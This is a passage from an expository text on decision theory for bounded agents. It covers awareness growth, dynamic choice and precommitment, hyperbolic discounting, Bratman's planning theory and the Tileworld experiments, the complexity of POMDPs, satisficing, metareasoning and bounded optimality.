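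The rule doesn't determine the probability of 0.1 that she gives a closure. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) observe in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that it leaves the new probabilities partly undetermined, and they add an assumption to narrow the possible values. A discovery may also show that something she believed possible is impossible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the model to allow for this.

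Keeping the ratios is sometimes a mistake. Suppose the commuter hears about a marathon that she thinks has a 10% chance of taking place today and would certainly jam the fast road. If her 0.3 credence in a jam was a judgment about ordinary days, she should now raise it to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. This changes the ratio of clear to jammed, although she has only thought of a new cause. If she got the 0.3 by counting jams over several years, the count already included marathon days and she can keep it at 0.3. The right response depends on where her old credence came from, which she can't tell from the ratio alone.

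In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the conservative idea behind conditionalisation extends to such cases. According to a summary of their joint work from Stockholm University, they argue that the principle of keeping the ratios doesn't hold in general and that the arguments for it aren't compelling. They defend a more restricted version of the principle.

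The philosopher Anna Mahtani has raised counterexamples that depend on which propositions the ratios apply to. The commuter faces this difficulty when she finds a parcel on her office desk. She thinks that either her boss, a man, or her assistant, a woman, must have left it, and gives each a credence of 0.5. As far as she knows, no other women work there, so "my assistant left it" and "a woman left it" are equally likely. Then it occurs to her that a second woman may have joined the office. She can no longer preserve the ratios of both propositions to "my boss left it". If her assistant and her boss remain equally likely, a woman is now more likely than her boss, and if a woman and her boss remain equally likely, her assistant is now less likely than her boss.

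In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds by dividing the task into two stages. The agent first works out how its new set of possibilities relates to the old one, then assigns credences. The commuter would first have to decide whether her old credence of 0.5 was about her assistant in particular or about whichever woman was in the office. She can then keep the corresponding ratio, but she cannot use conditionalisation or reverse Bayesianism to make that decision.

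## Keeping to a plan or deciding again

After updating its world model, the agent starts the five steps again, but the steps don't specify how soon. A commuter would be late for her meeting if she worked out her route again at every junction, but if she never reconsidered, she would follow her plan into a queue she could see ahead. She also has to predict her own later choices when she plans, because a plan is no use if she will abandon it halfway.

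An agent that changes its plan in response to news is applying the fifth step. The choice is harder when the agent can foresee that it will want to drop its plan.

### Ulysses and the sirens

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail home to Ithaca past an island of sirens, whose singing makes sailors want to stay. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, or he can sail unbound. He would most like to hear the song unbound and then sail home. His second choice is to get home after the humiliation of being tied up, and his last is to stay on the island for good. But he knows that the song will change his preferences so that he wants to stay.

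A naive Ulysses would assume he could follow whichever path he now likes best. He would sail unbound, intending to continue home, and end up on the island. The objection is that he bases his choice on a plan he has every reason to think he won't carry out.

A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that he would end up on the island if he sailed unbound, so he treats his later self as an opponent and has himself tied to the mast, as he does in the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to deny that he chooses wisely. Some philosophers still consider him less than fully rational over the whole voyage, because he accepts the ropes when he could have made the same journey without them.

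A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then keeps to it. Defenders of resolute choice, such as the philosopher Edward McClennen, mainly have in mind agents whose tastes stay the same but whose preferences violate the independence axiom. Ulysses's tastes change, so their advice to him is the same as the sophisticated chooser's, and they would not tell him to sail unbound and ignore the song.

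The cautious player in Allais's paradox is a better example. She prefers a guaranteed £1,000 to option D, but would choose D if she first learned that the ball wasn't red.

- If she is naive, she plans to take the £1,000 and then takes D.
- If she is sophisticated, she foresees the switch and pays to choose without the information.
- If she is resolute, she hears the information, takes the £1,000 as planned and pays nothing.

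Resoluteness saves her money, but she takes the £1,000 when she would rather have D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's overall preferences seems to contradict the idea of a preference. If she cares about keeping to her plans, the description of the outcomes should include this, and she may then prefer the £1,000. Alternatively, she may be unable to depart from the plan once she has made it, in which case it binds her as the ropes would and she has no second choice to make.

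### How a plan reverses itself

People abandon some plans merely because time passes. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) considered a consumer who decides how to spread his spending over the years. The consumer will generally not follow the plan he first thought best, even if everything turns out as he expected. Strotz traced this to discounting by distance from the present. Someone may care more about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is the same in June as in August. But if he cares more about whatever is close, the dates he cares more about change as time passes.

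The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that people and animals discount hyperbolically, which means that the value of a reward is inversely related to its delay. In the most common version,

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the reward's value if it is immediate, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, describes people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years, but often did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. The formula gives this pattern if utility is proportional to money and k is 2 per year. The table compares it with exponential discounting at a factor of 0.8 per year. The $100 always arrives two years after the $50.

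| Years until the $50 | $50, hyperbolic | $100, hyperbolic | $50, exponential | $100, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 20.5 | 26.2 |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.8 | 45.8 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 40 | 51.2 |
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 64 |

From four years away, the hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the $100. She becomes indifferent when the $50 is a year and a half away, and after that she prefers the $50, though she has learned nothing new about either payment. When the $50 arrives, she values it two and a half times as much as the $100.

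The exponential discounter never switches, because she always values the $100 at 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 times as much as the $50. Impatience alone doesn't cause reversals, since a less patient exponential discounter, with a factor of 0.6, would prefer the $50 however far away the payments were (2 × 0.6² = 0.72).

Strotz proved that only exponential discounting guarantees that an agent who decides again will confirm its old plan, whatever the rewards. Let λ(D) be the weight the agent gives to a reward D years away. After s years, the weight on that reward changes from λ(D) to λ(D − s). The agent is certain to confirm its plan only if this change multiplies the weights on all future rewards by the same number, which requires λ(D) = γᴰ for some constant γ.

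There is good evidence that people's preferences do reverse. In Kirby and Herrnstein's *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), 34 of 36 participants switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both grew shorter. Experimenters have found the same switch in pigeons.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain. Many economists use David Laibson's formula, which discounts exponentially but multiplies the value of every delayed reward by a further factor, β. This predicts a switch when the $50 is available at once, but not the switch between four years and one, because β then applies to both payments and cancels out. Ainslie takes such cases as evidence for the pure hyperbolic curve. But *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* reports that earlier studies had failed to confirm hyperbolic predictions of when reversals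 happen, though those studies had ignored the effect of a reward's size on how steeply people discount it.

An agent who expects to reverse her plan can precommit by removing the later option, as Ulysses did with the ropes, or by attaching a penalty to it. Strotz had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. In one of Ainslie's experiments, pigeons pecked a key whose only effect was to prevent them from later choosing a small, immediate portion of food. Strotz thought people don't precommit more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will come up, so they also value keeping their options open. His alternative, known as sophisticated choice, is to choose the best of the plans that one will actually follow.

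Another remedy, which Ainslie suggests, is to treat today's choice as a test case for similar choices later. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter faces three such choices, with the $50 payments due in one, four and seven years. She values the three smaller payments together at about 25.6 and the three larger ones at about 27.2. If she considered the first choice alone, she would take the $50. But if she believes that giving in now means giving in every time, she prefers to wait, so she keeps to her plan without acting against her present preferences. The remedy stops working if she finds an excuse to treat today as an exception. Ainslie acknowledges that researchers have studied this prediction less than his others.

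### Intentions that settle a question

An agent whose preferences never reverse still has a reason not to keep reopening its decisions, because deliberation takes time. Bratman (1987) built a theory of planning on this point. On his view, an intention is more than a strong desire because it settles what to do. Someone who intends to go to the library this afternoon treats whether to go as settled, and normally keeps doing so until then.

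Her intention then shapes her further thinking. It gives her the problem of how to get to the library and rules out options that conflict with going. It also lets her plan the evening assuming she will have been there. Her plan can be partial. For example, she can decide to buy a book today and choose later whether to pay by card or in cash. But her plan has to be consistent with her other plans, so she can't intend to spend all her cash at lunch and then pay for the book in cash. She also has to fill in the missing steps in time to act.

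The expected-utility rule requires only credences and utilities. Bratman adds a record of what the agent has already decided. Computer scientists turned his theory into the belief-desire-intention architecture, a design for programs that store all three. The lecture notes *The Observation-Thought-Decision-Action Cycle* build up a simple version as an algorithm:

1. Start with a set of beliefs.
2. Observe the world and revise the beliefs.
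3. Use the beliefs and standing goals to generate desires, which are aims the agent could pursue now.
4. Select one desire as the intention.
5. Construct a plan for achieving it, or retrieve one from a library of plans.
6. Carry out the first action in the plan and delete it. Repeat until the plan is empty.
7. Return to step 2.

The notes illustrate the loop with a hungry fox and a crow holding cheese. The fox plans to praise the crow so that it sings and drops the cheese, and then to pick the cheese up. Under this version of the algorithm, the fox makes no observations during the sixth step, so it tries to pick up the cheese even if the crow hasn't dropped it. A designer can fix this by having the fox look again after every action and return to the third step if necessary. But if the fox returns there every time, it loses the benefit of settling on an intention.

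Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, proposed a filter to decide when an agent should think again. When a new option comes up, the agent checks whether it is compatible with existing plans. If it is, the agent considers it. If not, the agent ignores it unless it meets an override condition, such as offering a large saving. The check has to be much quicker than full deliberation to be useful.

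Their example is Rosie, a robot that arrives to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer display. If she finds that someone has merely turned down the contrast, reconsidering her plan is clearly worthwhile. If she finds that she could repair the old tube, she may spend so long comparing repair with replacement that the delay outweighs the benefit of choosing better. If she finds a spare tube slightly different from the one she brought, she may do best to ignore it, even if it is a little better.

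No filter can get every such case right. To reconsider only when it would lead to a worthwhile change, Rosie would have to know the result of deliberating before she started, and she could then adopt the new option without deliberating. A designer can only choose which mistakes to risk. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should be quick to consider alternatives to replacing one. If the available tubes are nearly identical, she should keep to the one she brought.

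### Testing commitment in Tileworld

Tileworld is a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by carrying tiles to holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets, so a hole may vanish while the agent is on its way there. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to show that committing to plans can benefit an agent.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Martha Pollack repeated and extended their work in a more complicated Tileworld. Her agent also had to refuel, could stockpile tiles, and scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. The least committed agent always stopped to assess the changes it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before completing its plan. She ran 51 trials of each of the 154 combinations, and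 each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, a tick being the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest of the eleven rates. Scores varied widely in the slowest world because the agents could sometimes complete every task, and both agents did very badly in the fastest. Increasing commitment helped up to a point, then made no further difference.

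As the rate of change increased, the advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. When the world changes slowly, few new options come up and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them helps little. As change speeds up, an agent that keeps stopping to think loses more. But the agent can also complete a smaller share of its tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity does more harm. The results come from one artificial world, and the balance would presumably shift for an agent that could think much faster or more slowly.

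### Keeping a plan one no longer prefers

The committed agent in Tileworld does well because it doesn't stop to compare its plan with the alternatives. Its success doesn't justify keeping to a plan after making that comparison and finding a better one. Strotz held that it is irrational to follow a plan that is no longer the best merely because it once was.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle tests this view. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and by the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so drinking would gain you nothing. If you know you will see this tomorrow, you can hardly form the intention tonight, so you don't get the money.

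According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier reply that we should judge ways of deliberating rather than single actions, and that a rational person follows whichever way serves her concerns best. Someone who sticks to plans she did well to adopt can intend to drink the toxin, and ends up with $1 million and a day's illness, while someone who always takes the best action available at the time ends up with neither. On this view, it is rational to drink the toxin.

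Gauthier doesn't require people to keep every commitment. According to *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff, 2022), his condition is that you must expect your life to go better if you keep to the plan than if you had never made the commitment. If the billionaire has paid, drinking meets this condition. If the payment turns out to be fake, drinking would leave you worse off than if you had ignored the offer, so you may leave the toxin alone.

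Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, argues that these cases arise because others can reliably predict what the agent will do. He compares them to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the usually closed box is open and you can see the $1 million inside. Taking both boxes would then gain you another $1,000, but people who would do so rarely find the million there. Greene proposes that an agent follow the plan that had the highest expected value at the start, rather than choose the action that has the highest expected value now. He thinks a theory of rationality should help the people who follow it succeed, and should not make them envy the irrational.

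Even if a disposition is worth having, the actions it produces may be irrational. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe expects the robber to kill them all even if he complies, so he takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. He staggers about telling the robber to go ahead, and since threats no longer work on him, the robber's best course is to leave. Taking the drug was rational, but Moe's behavior under its influence was not. Similarly, in the toxin puzzle, someone disposed to drink the toxin gets the money, but this doesn't show that there is any reason to drink once the money has arrived. Greene's argument succeeds only if we should judge an action by the rule that produced it. An engineer choosing a rule for a machine can leave that question open, because she is choosing the disposition itself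 and can compare how machines with different rules would fare.

Bratman defends a more limited kind of resoluteness, which Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" example illustrates. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers the next one. Yet at the highest settings he would be in agony, and he would give up all the money to return to 0. His preferences are circular, which is already irrational on the standard account, but he can't work out from that where to stop.

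Bratman answers that the self-torturer should plan to stop at some comfortable setting and keep to the plan, because if he abandons it whenever the next step looks better, he will end up at a setting he bitterly regrets. This test of later regret doesn't require anyone to drink the toxin, since a person who has the money and leaves the toxin alone has nothing to regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that the self-torturer should stop, but no such agreement that it is rational to drink the toxin. In later work, Bratman suggests that there may be rational pressure on someone like the self-torturer to change his preferences, so that he need not act against them.

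The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the self-torturer needs a plan. They compare him to a woman who takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. No single second of browsing determines whether she finishes the memo, but enough of them will keep her from finishing. She has to stop in time, even though stopping at any particular second brings no benefit. She doesn't have to choose when to stop in advance, and if she planned to stop at three but stops at five past and still finishes the memo, she has made no mistake.

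## The cost of deciding

Hardly any agent could carry out the five steps in full, because the number of calculations grows too fast. Omohundro estimates that evaluating his formula in a straightforward way takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ calculations, for N time steps, S possible sensory inputs and A possible actions. With 10 inputs, 4 actions and 10 time steps, this comes to about 10¹⁷ calculations. A computer that performs a billion calculations a second would need more than three years. With 20 time steps, it would need about five million times the age of the universe.

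Storing beliefs also takes too much memory. In *Bounded Rationality*, Schwarz imagines a robot that has credences and utilities for 50 yes-or-no propositions, which he calls an "absurdly small number". Any combination of them may be true, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible worlds, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The robot needs a credence and a utility for each world, and storing them would fill about 18,000 one-terabyte drives. Whenever the robot learned something, it would have to revise its credences in all those worlds.

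Designers greatly reduce the number of probabilities a robot needs by assuming that the world has a simple structure. The Markov assumption does this for sequences of states, and conditional independence does it for sets of propositions. Suppose warm weather makes open windows and people on the street more likely, but once the robot knows whether it is warm, an open window is no further evidence about people on the street. The robot then needs five probabilities for these three propositions instead of seven. If 49 propositions all depended on the weather in this way and were otherwise unrelated, it would need only 99 probabilities instead of 2⁵⁰ − 1. If the propositions are related in other ways, the robot will still calculate quickly, but its model will be wrong.

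### Problems with no fast solution

A better method might need far fewer steps than Omohundro counts. Complexity theorists study how many steps any method can save. They usually call a method fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An exponential running time multiplies each time the problem grows by one unit.

When the agent can always see which state it is in, planning time grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and time steps. With at most K of each, working backwards from the end takes about K⁴ operations, or 100 million when K is 100. But a few features can describe a huge number of states. For example, 50 true-or-false propositions give 2⁵⁰ states. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* reports that when a problem's description lists features instead of states, even planning without uncertainty takes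 exponential time in the worst case.

Planning is much harder when the agent sees only part of the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best policy is then PSPACE-complete, even for a limited number of time steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of PSPACE, and few computer scientists believe that such a method exists. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that an agent most likely couldn't follow the best policy with only polynomial time and memory while it acts, even after unlimited preparation.

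*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that when an agent has only probabilistic information about the state and an infinite or indefinite horizon, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches a given value. This remains true with discounting, but a discounting agent can come as close to the best value as it likes by ignoring the distant future. If the discount factor is 0.9 and no daily reward exceeds 1, everything after the hundredth day adds less than 0.0003, though the agent still has to plan the first hundred days.

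Finding a nearly optimal policy can also be hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, fast methods are unlikely to guarantee a policy within a fixed distance of the best one.

These proofs concern worst cases, which may be unlike the problems agents face. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, point out that in the hard cases behind one of the 1987 proofs, the agent observes nothing about the state. They assume instead that observations are at least somewhat informative, as with a sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise. The agent's initial beliefs then soon stop mattering, so it can plan almost optimally from a short record of recent observations and actions.

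*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) needs only a weaker condition. There must be a rule that guesses the state from the current observation and is right with at least a fixed probability, whatever the state is. The commuter's traffic announcer meets this condition, because his report is correct with a probability of at least 0.8 whether the road is clear or jammed. If his errors are independent, the chance that he was wrong on five mornings in a row is at most 1 in 3,000. The commuter doesn't know which report was right, but she can assign a probability to each possibility and work forward from there to get a short summary of her history that is accurate enough for planning.

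The improvement is large, but the problem is still far from easy. "Quasipolynomial" means roughly that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, an exponential method might take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹, while a quasipolynomial method might take 1,000 raised to the power of its binary logarithm, or about 10³⁰. Golowich and colleagues also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can do much better for their class of problems.

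### Choosing well without calculating

None of these results refutes expected utility as a standard of choice, because the standard doesn't require anyone to calculate. By that standard, calculating can even be the worse option. Suppose the commuter can take the slow road, take the fast road, or work out which is better and then take it. If she calculates, she will choose the slow road, so calculating is worth 0.75 minus the value of the time it takes. Taking the slow road at once is worth the full 0.75. Schwarz sets a general version of this argument as an exercise in *Bounded Rationality*.

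The argument works only for an agent who already knows which option has the highest expected utility. A real commuter may not know, so she needs a way to find a good option without too much time or effort. In many decisions, one option is obviously best. In others, she can rely on the habits and plans Schwarz mentions, as most people do when they brush their teeth in the morning.

Schwarz adds that what people value can make their decisions easier. A soldier who cares a great deal about obeying orders can usually maximise his expected utility by doing as he is told, and someone who values habit can do so by repeating what she did yesterday. The preference for known odds in Ellsberg's paradox may have a similar explanation, since it spares people the work of estimating unknown ones.

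A bonus for the habitual choice makes the standard easier to meet by changing the goals. Suppose the commuter adds 0.1 to the utility of her usual slow road, raising it from 0.75 to 0.85, and the fast road then improves until it is worth 0.8. Taking the slow road is correct by her new utilities, but it loses her 0.05 every morning by her old ones. A habit is an easy way to meet the original standard only as long as it leads to the option that is best without the bonus.

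### Stopping at good enough

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wanted a theory of choice that real people could follow. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that he knew of no evidence that people perform the classical calculations when a choice is at all complex. His alternative, later named satisficing, is to set an aspiration level, look at options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers at least that much.

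One objection is that the seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are above his aspiration level. Simon replied that a seller often has to accept or reject each offer before he sees the next, so he may never be able to choose between the two prices.

The level the seller sets affects how well he does. As an invented example, suppose each offer is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and he spends $200 waiting for each one.

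| Lowest price he accepts | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (any offer) | 1 | $15,000 | $14,800 |
| $15,000 | 2 | $17,500 | $17,100 |
| $18,000 | 5 | $19,000 | $18,000 |
| $19,900 | 100 | $19,950 | −$50 |

The best level is $18,000. If he already has an offer at that price, the next one has a 20% chance of being higher, by $1,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting for it is $200, which equals the cost of waiting. If his utility is proportional to money, satisficing by accepting the first offer of $18,000 or more also maximises his expected utility.

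But to find that level, the seller has to know the distribution of offers and do the calculation. Simon's seller can start from a rough guess and adjust it, for example by lowering his level after a run of poor offers. In this example, he gets about 70% of the possible improvement over accepting the first offer if he guesses $15,000. A guess that is far too high does much more harm than one that is somewhat too low.

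Simon also tried his approach on two chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. Simon looked for a move that led to a clearly won position and then checked the opponent's replies, so he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. This method saves work only if enough of the winning positions are easy to recognise.

A satisficer still chooses by goals but treats all outcomes above the aspiration level as equally good. If he sets a separate level for each attribute, he doesn't need a common scale either, but he can no longer trade one attribute against another. Someone with a rent limit of £800 would reject a flat at £805 even if it was twice as large as the others.

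*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) objects that satisficing makes sense only as a compromise between the benefits of further search and its cost, so someone who reaches his aspiration level quickly and easily should raise it. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than 60 years of research and concludes that how well satisficing works depends on the problem. It usually gives worse results than optimising when people know all the options, outcomes and probabilities and can do the calculation, but it can give better results than more complex strategies when they don't know them or can't do the calculation.

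### Thinking as an action

An agent can weigh the cost of further thought just as Simon's seller weighs the cost of finding another offer. I. J. Good, who proved that free information is never harmful, proposed in 1971 that agents should maximise expected utility after allowing for the cost of deliberation. He called this "type II" rationality to distinguish it from ordinary rationality, which ignores that cost.

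In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory of when a program should compute. In simplified form, the value of a computation c is

value of c = E[U(a′) − U(a)] − cost of the time c takes

where a is the action that looks best now, a′ is the action that will look best after the computation, and U is each action's expected utility as estimated after the computation. E stands for the average over the possible results. The agent should compute while some computation has a positive value, and otherwise act.

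Suppose the commuter thinks of a route through the side streets. She first guesses that it is worth 0.7, less than the slow road's 0.75. If she counted the traffic lights and turnings on her map, her estimate would change to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. She would switch if it rose to 0.9, gaining 0.15, and otherwise stay with the slow road. The expected gain from counting is therefore 0.075, so she should do it if the time and effort it takes are worth less to her than that.

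*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a student's summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, gives two reasons not to compute. The time it takes may outweigh the expected gain, or the result may not change the choice. For example, if the commuter's estimate could only change to 0.74 or 0.66, she would take the slow road either way.

This is the same reasoning as for the value of information, except that the commuter needs no new information from outside, because everything she needs is already on the map. An ideal agent would gain nothing by thinking, because it would already know all the consequences of its own beliefs. Good's approach therefore gives up the assumption that the agent has this knowledge but keeps the rule of maximising expected utility.

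An agent that evaluates one computation at a time may also stop too early. Suppose counting the lights would raise or lower the commuter's estimate by 0.04, and counting the turnings would do the same independently. Neither count alone can lift the estimate from 0.7 to above 0.75, so each seems worthless. But there is a one-in-four chance that both are favourable, which would raise the estimate to 0.78. Together, the two counts have an expected gain of 0.0075. To notice this, the agent has to evaluate combinations of computations, which takes more thought.

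### Deciding how long to think

The agent also has to work out the value of a computation, which itself takes time. Before the commuter estimates whether counting the traffic lights is worthwhile, she could ask whether that estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. If she had to justify every calculation with an earlier one, she could never begin.

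Even at the first level, deciding what to think about is often harder than the original decision, as Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Suppose a chess program has time to examine 10 of 30 possible positions. There are about 30 million ways to choose the 10, so comparing every choice would take far longer than examining all 30 positions.

Programs stop the regress with a simple rule. A chess program may look ahead a fixed number of moves, or use estimates that its designers worked out beforehand. Good proposed a fairly simple rule for chess. Such rules work well in practice, but Russell and Subramanian point out that they are far from optimal and that type II rationality can't justify them. If the only question is which thoughts would lead to the best decision in the current position, there is no reason to follow a rule that sometimes selects worse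 ones, because the rule's advantage appears only over many positions.

### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian conclude that a standard for limited agents should apply to programs instead of single actions or single deliberations. In their terms, a chess program that always finds the best move has "calculative rationality" even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. In a tournament it would lose on time. A "bounded-optimal" program is the one that gets the best results on a particular machine in a particular range of situations:

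l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that can run on M

M is the machine, E is the set of environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of everything that happens when the machine runs program l. Since V covers the time spent computing, a program that computes for too long gets a low score. By definition, at least one program on the list has the highest score, so it is always possible to meet the standard.

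Their main example is a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters into bins. If it hasn't dealt with a letter when the next one arrives, it jams. Suppose it can use three reading procedures, and when its time runs out it acts on the best result it has so far.

| Procedure | Running time | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

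If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the machine should use the slow procedure, and if it always arrives after 6 seconds, the medium one. If the arrival time is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 seconds, the slow procedure finishes only 30% of the time and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium procedure finishes half the time and is worth 0.25. Running the fast procedure before the medium one is worth the same, because the extra chance of having some result exactly makes up for the delay. The designer has decided in advance how long the sorter should think, which ends the regress for the machine.

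The designer still has to find the best program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't say which of them plays the best chess. They therefore also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. But a long search can still be worthwhile, because the resulting program will handle millions of letters.

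A bounded-optimal program may still make individual choices that look foolish. The sorter may reject a letter that it could have read in another two seconds, even on a day when no other letter is coming. Expected utility remains the measure of success, but it is used to judge the program, and no single action has to maximise it. Greene proposed the same shift from actions to rules for the toxin puzzle. Which program is optimal also depends on the machine and on the designer's probabilities for different environments, so a program that is optimal in one sorting office may do badly in another.

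### Rationally shaped minds

Omohundro reached a similar position by changing his formula. In Omohundro (2011), *Talk at Monash University, Australia*, he called the result a theory of "rationally-shaped minds". A shaper, such as a company building a robot, chooses one mind M from a class C of minds that are small and fast enough, so as to maximise

Σ U(S₁, …, Sₙ) × P(S₁, …, Sₙ | A₁ᴹ, …, Aₙᴹ)

where the sum covers all possible sequences of inputs, and Aₜᴹ is what the mind does at step t. The mind has a limited number of internal states. At each step, its new state depends only on its previous state and the latest input, and its action depends only on its new state. In the original formula the agent solves a maximisation problem for every action. Here the shaper solves one for the whole mind, as in bounded optimality.

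Omohundro's slides arrange such minds by how much computing they need. If food is always to the left and an electric shock to the right, the best mind moves left every time. If the food's position varies, a mind that reacts to its current input does better. With 10 possible inputs and 4 actions, there are only 4¹⁰ of these reactive minds, or about a million, so a shaper could test them all. The higher levels are minds that learn, remember episodes, deliberate, reason about their own reasoning and improve themselves, with full rationality at the top. The best level depends on the environment and the price of computing. In a simple environment, the gains from a more powerful mind are soon smaller than the price of the extra computing.

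Omohundro conjectured that self-improving minds would converge on good approximations to the best mind for their resources. But a mind that redesigns itself has to use its own resources for the search that a separate shaper would otherwise perform.

### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists use a similar idea to explain how people think. In 2020 Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a method called resource-rational analysis. A researcher describes the problem a mental ability solves, then lists the strategies people might use and the time and effort each takes. She works out which strategy gives the best results once time and effort are taken into account, and compares it with what people do. If they don't match, she revises her assumptions and tries again. In a conversation published by Edge, a website about science and ideas, Griffiths says the approach is closely related to Russell's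 bounded optimality. He wants a better account of how agents with limited resources should act, both to understand people and to build AI systems that can understand them.

Under this method, a decision that looks careless to an observer can be sensible. Suppose the commuter chooses between two unfamiliar roads by recalling earlier trips and going with the majority. Each memory independently favours the better road with probability 0.7, and choosing that road is worth 1 more than choosing the other. One memory gives her a 70% chance of choosing correctly, three give 78% and five give 84%. If recalling each memory takes time and effort worth 0.05, she does best to recall only one, which gives a net value of 0.65 compared with 0.63 for three.

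The same example shows why critics worry that the method can explain too much. If each memory costs only 0.01, the best number of memories is 11. A researcher who can choose the cost after seeing the data can therefore present either one memory or 11 as optimal. Her explanation is more convincing if she measures the cost separately, or if she changes it, for instance by putting people under time pressure, and correctly predicts how their behaviour will change.

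Another objection is that finding the best strategy may be harder than solving the original problem. Evolution and learning could have done part of this search, but neither guarantees the best one. A strategy may also rank first only because the researcher left out a better one. Resource-rational analysis keeps expected utility as its benchmark but counts the time and effort of thinking against a strategy. Experiments are needed to test whether people come close to that benchmark.

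### Decision trees too large to model

Hammond starts from a decision tree that is too large to analyse in full. The agent cuts off some branches and replaces each with an estimate of what it is worth. This "subjective evaluation" should approximate the expected utility that a complete analysis would give. The agent then solves the smaller tree by backward induction, treating the estimates as utilities. Hammond argues that the usual justifications for maximising expected utility also apply to the smaller tree.

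The estimates needn't be exact. In the two-day example, where a jam lasts through both days, the commuter should try the fast road first because she can use it again if it is clear. Suppose she cuts the tree after finding the fast road clear and guesses that the second day would be worth x. Starting with the fast road is then worth 0.7 × (1 + x) + 0.3 × 0.75, compared with 1.5 for taking the slow road twice. The true value of x is 1, but she will choose correctly with any guess above about 0.82. If she assumes that the second day will be worth 0.75 whatever she learns, she will wrongly choose the slow road.

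Chess players rely on such estimates because they can seldom follow a position to the end of the game. Complete tables of best play exist only for positions with at most seven pieces. For other positions, a program can use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many partly random games from a position and takes their average score as the position's value.

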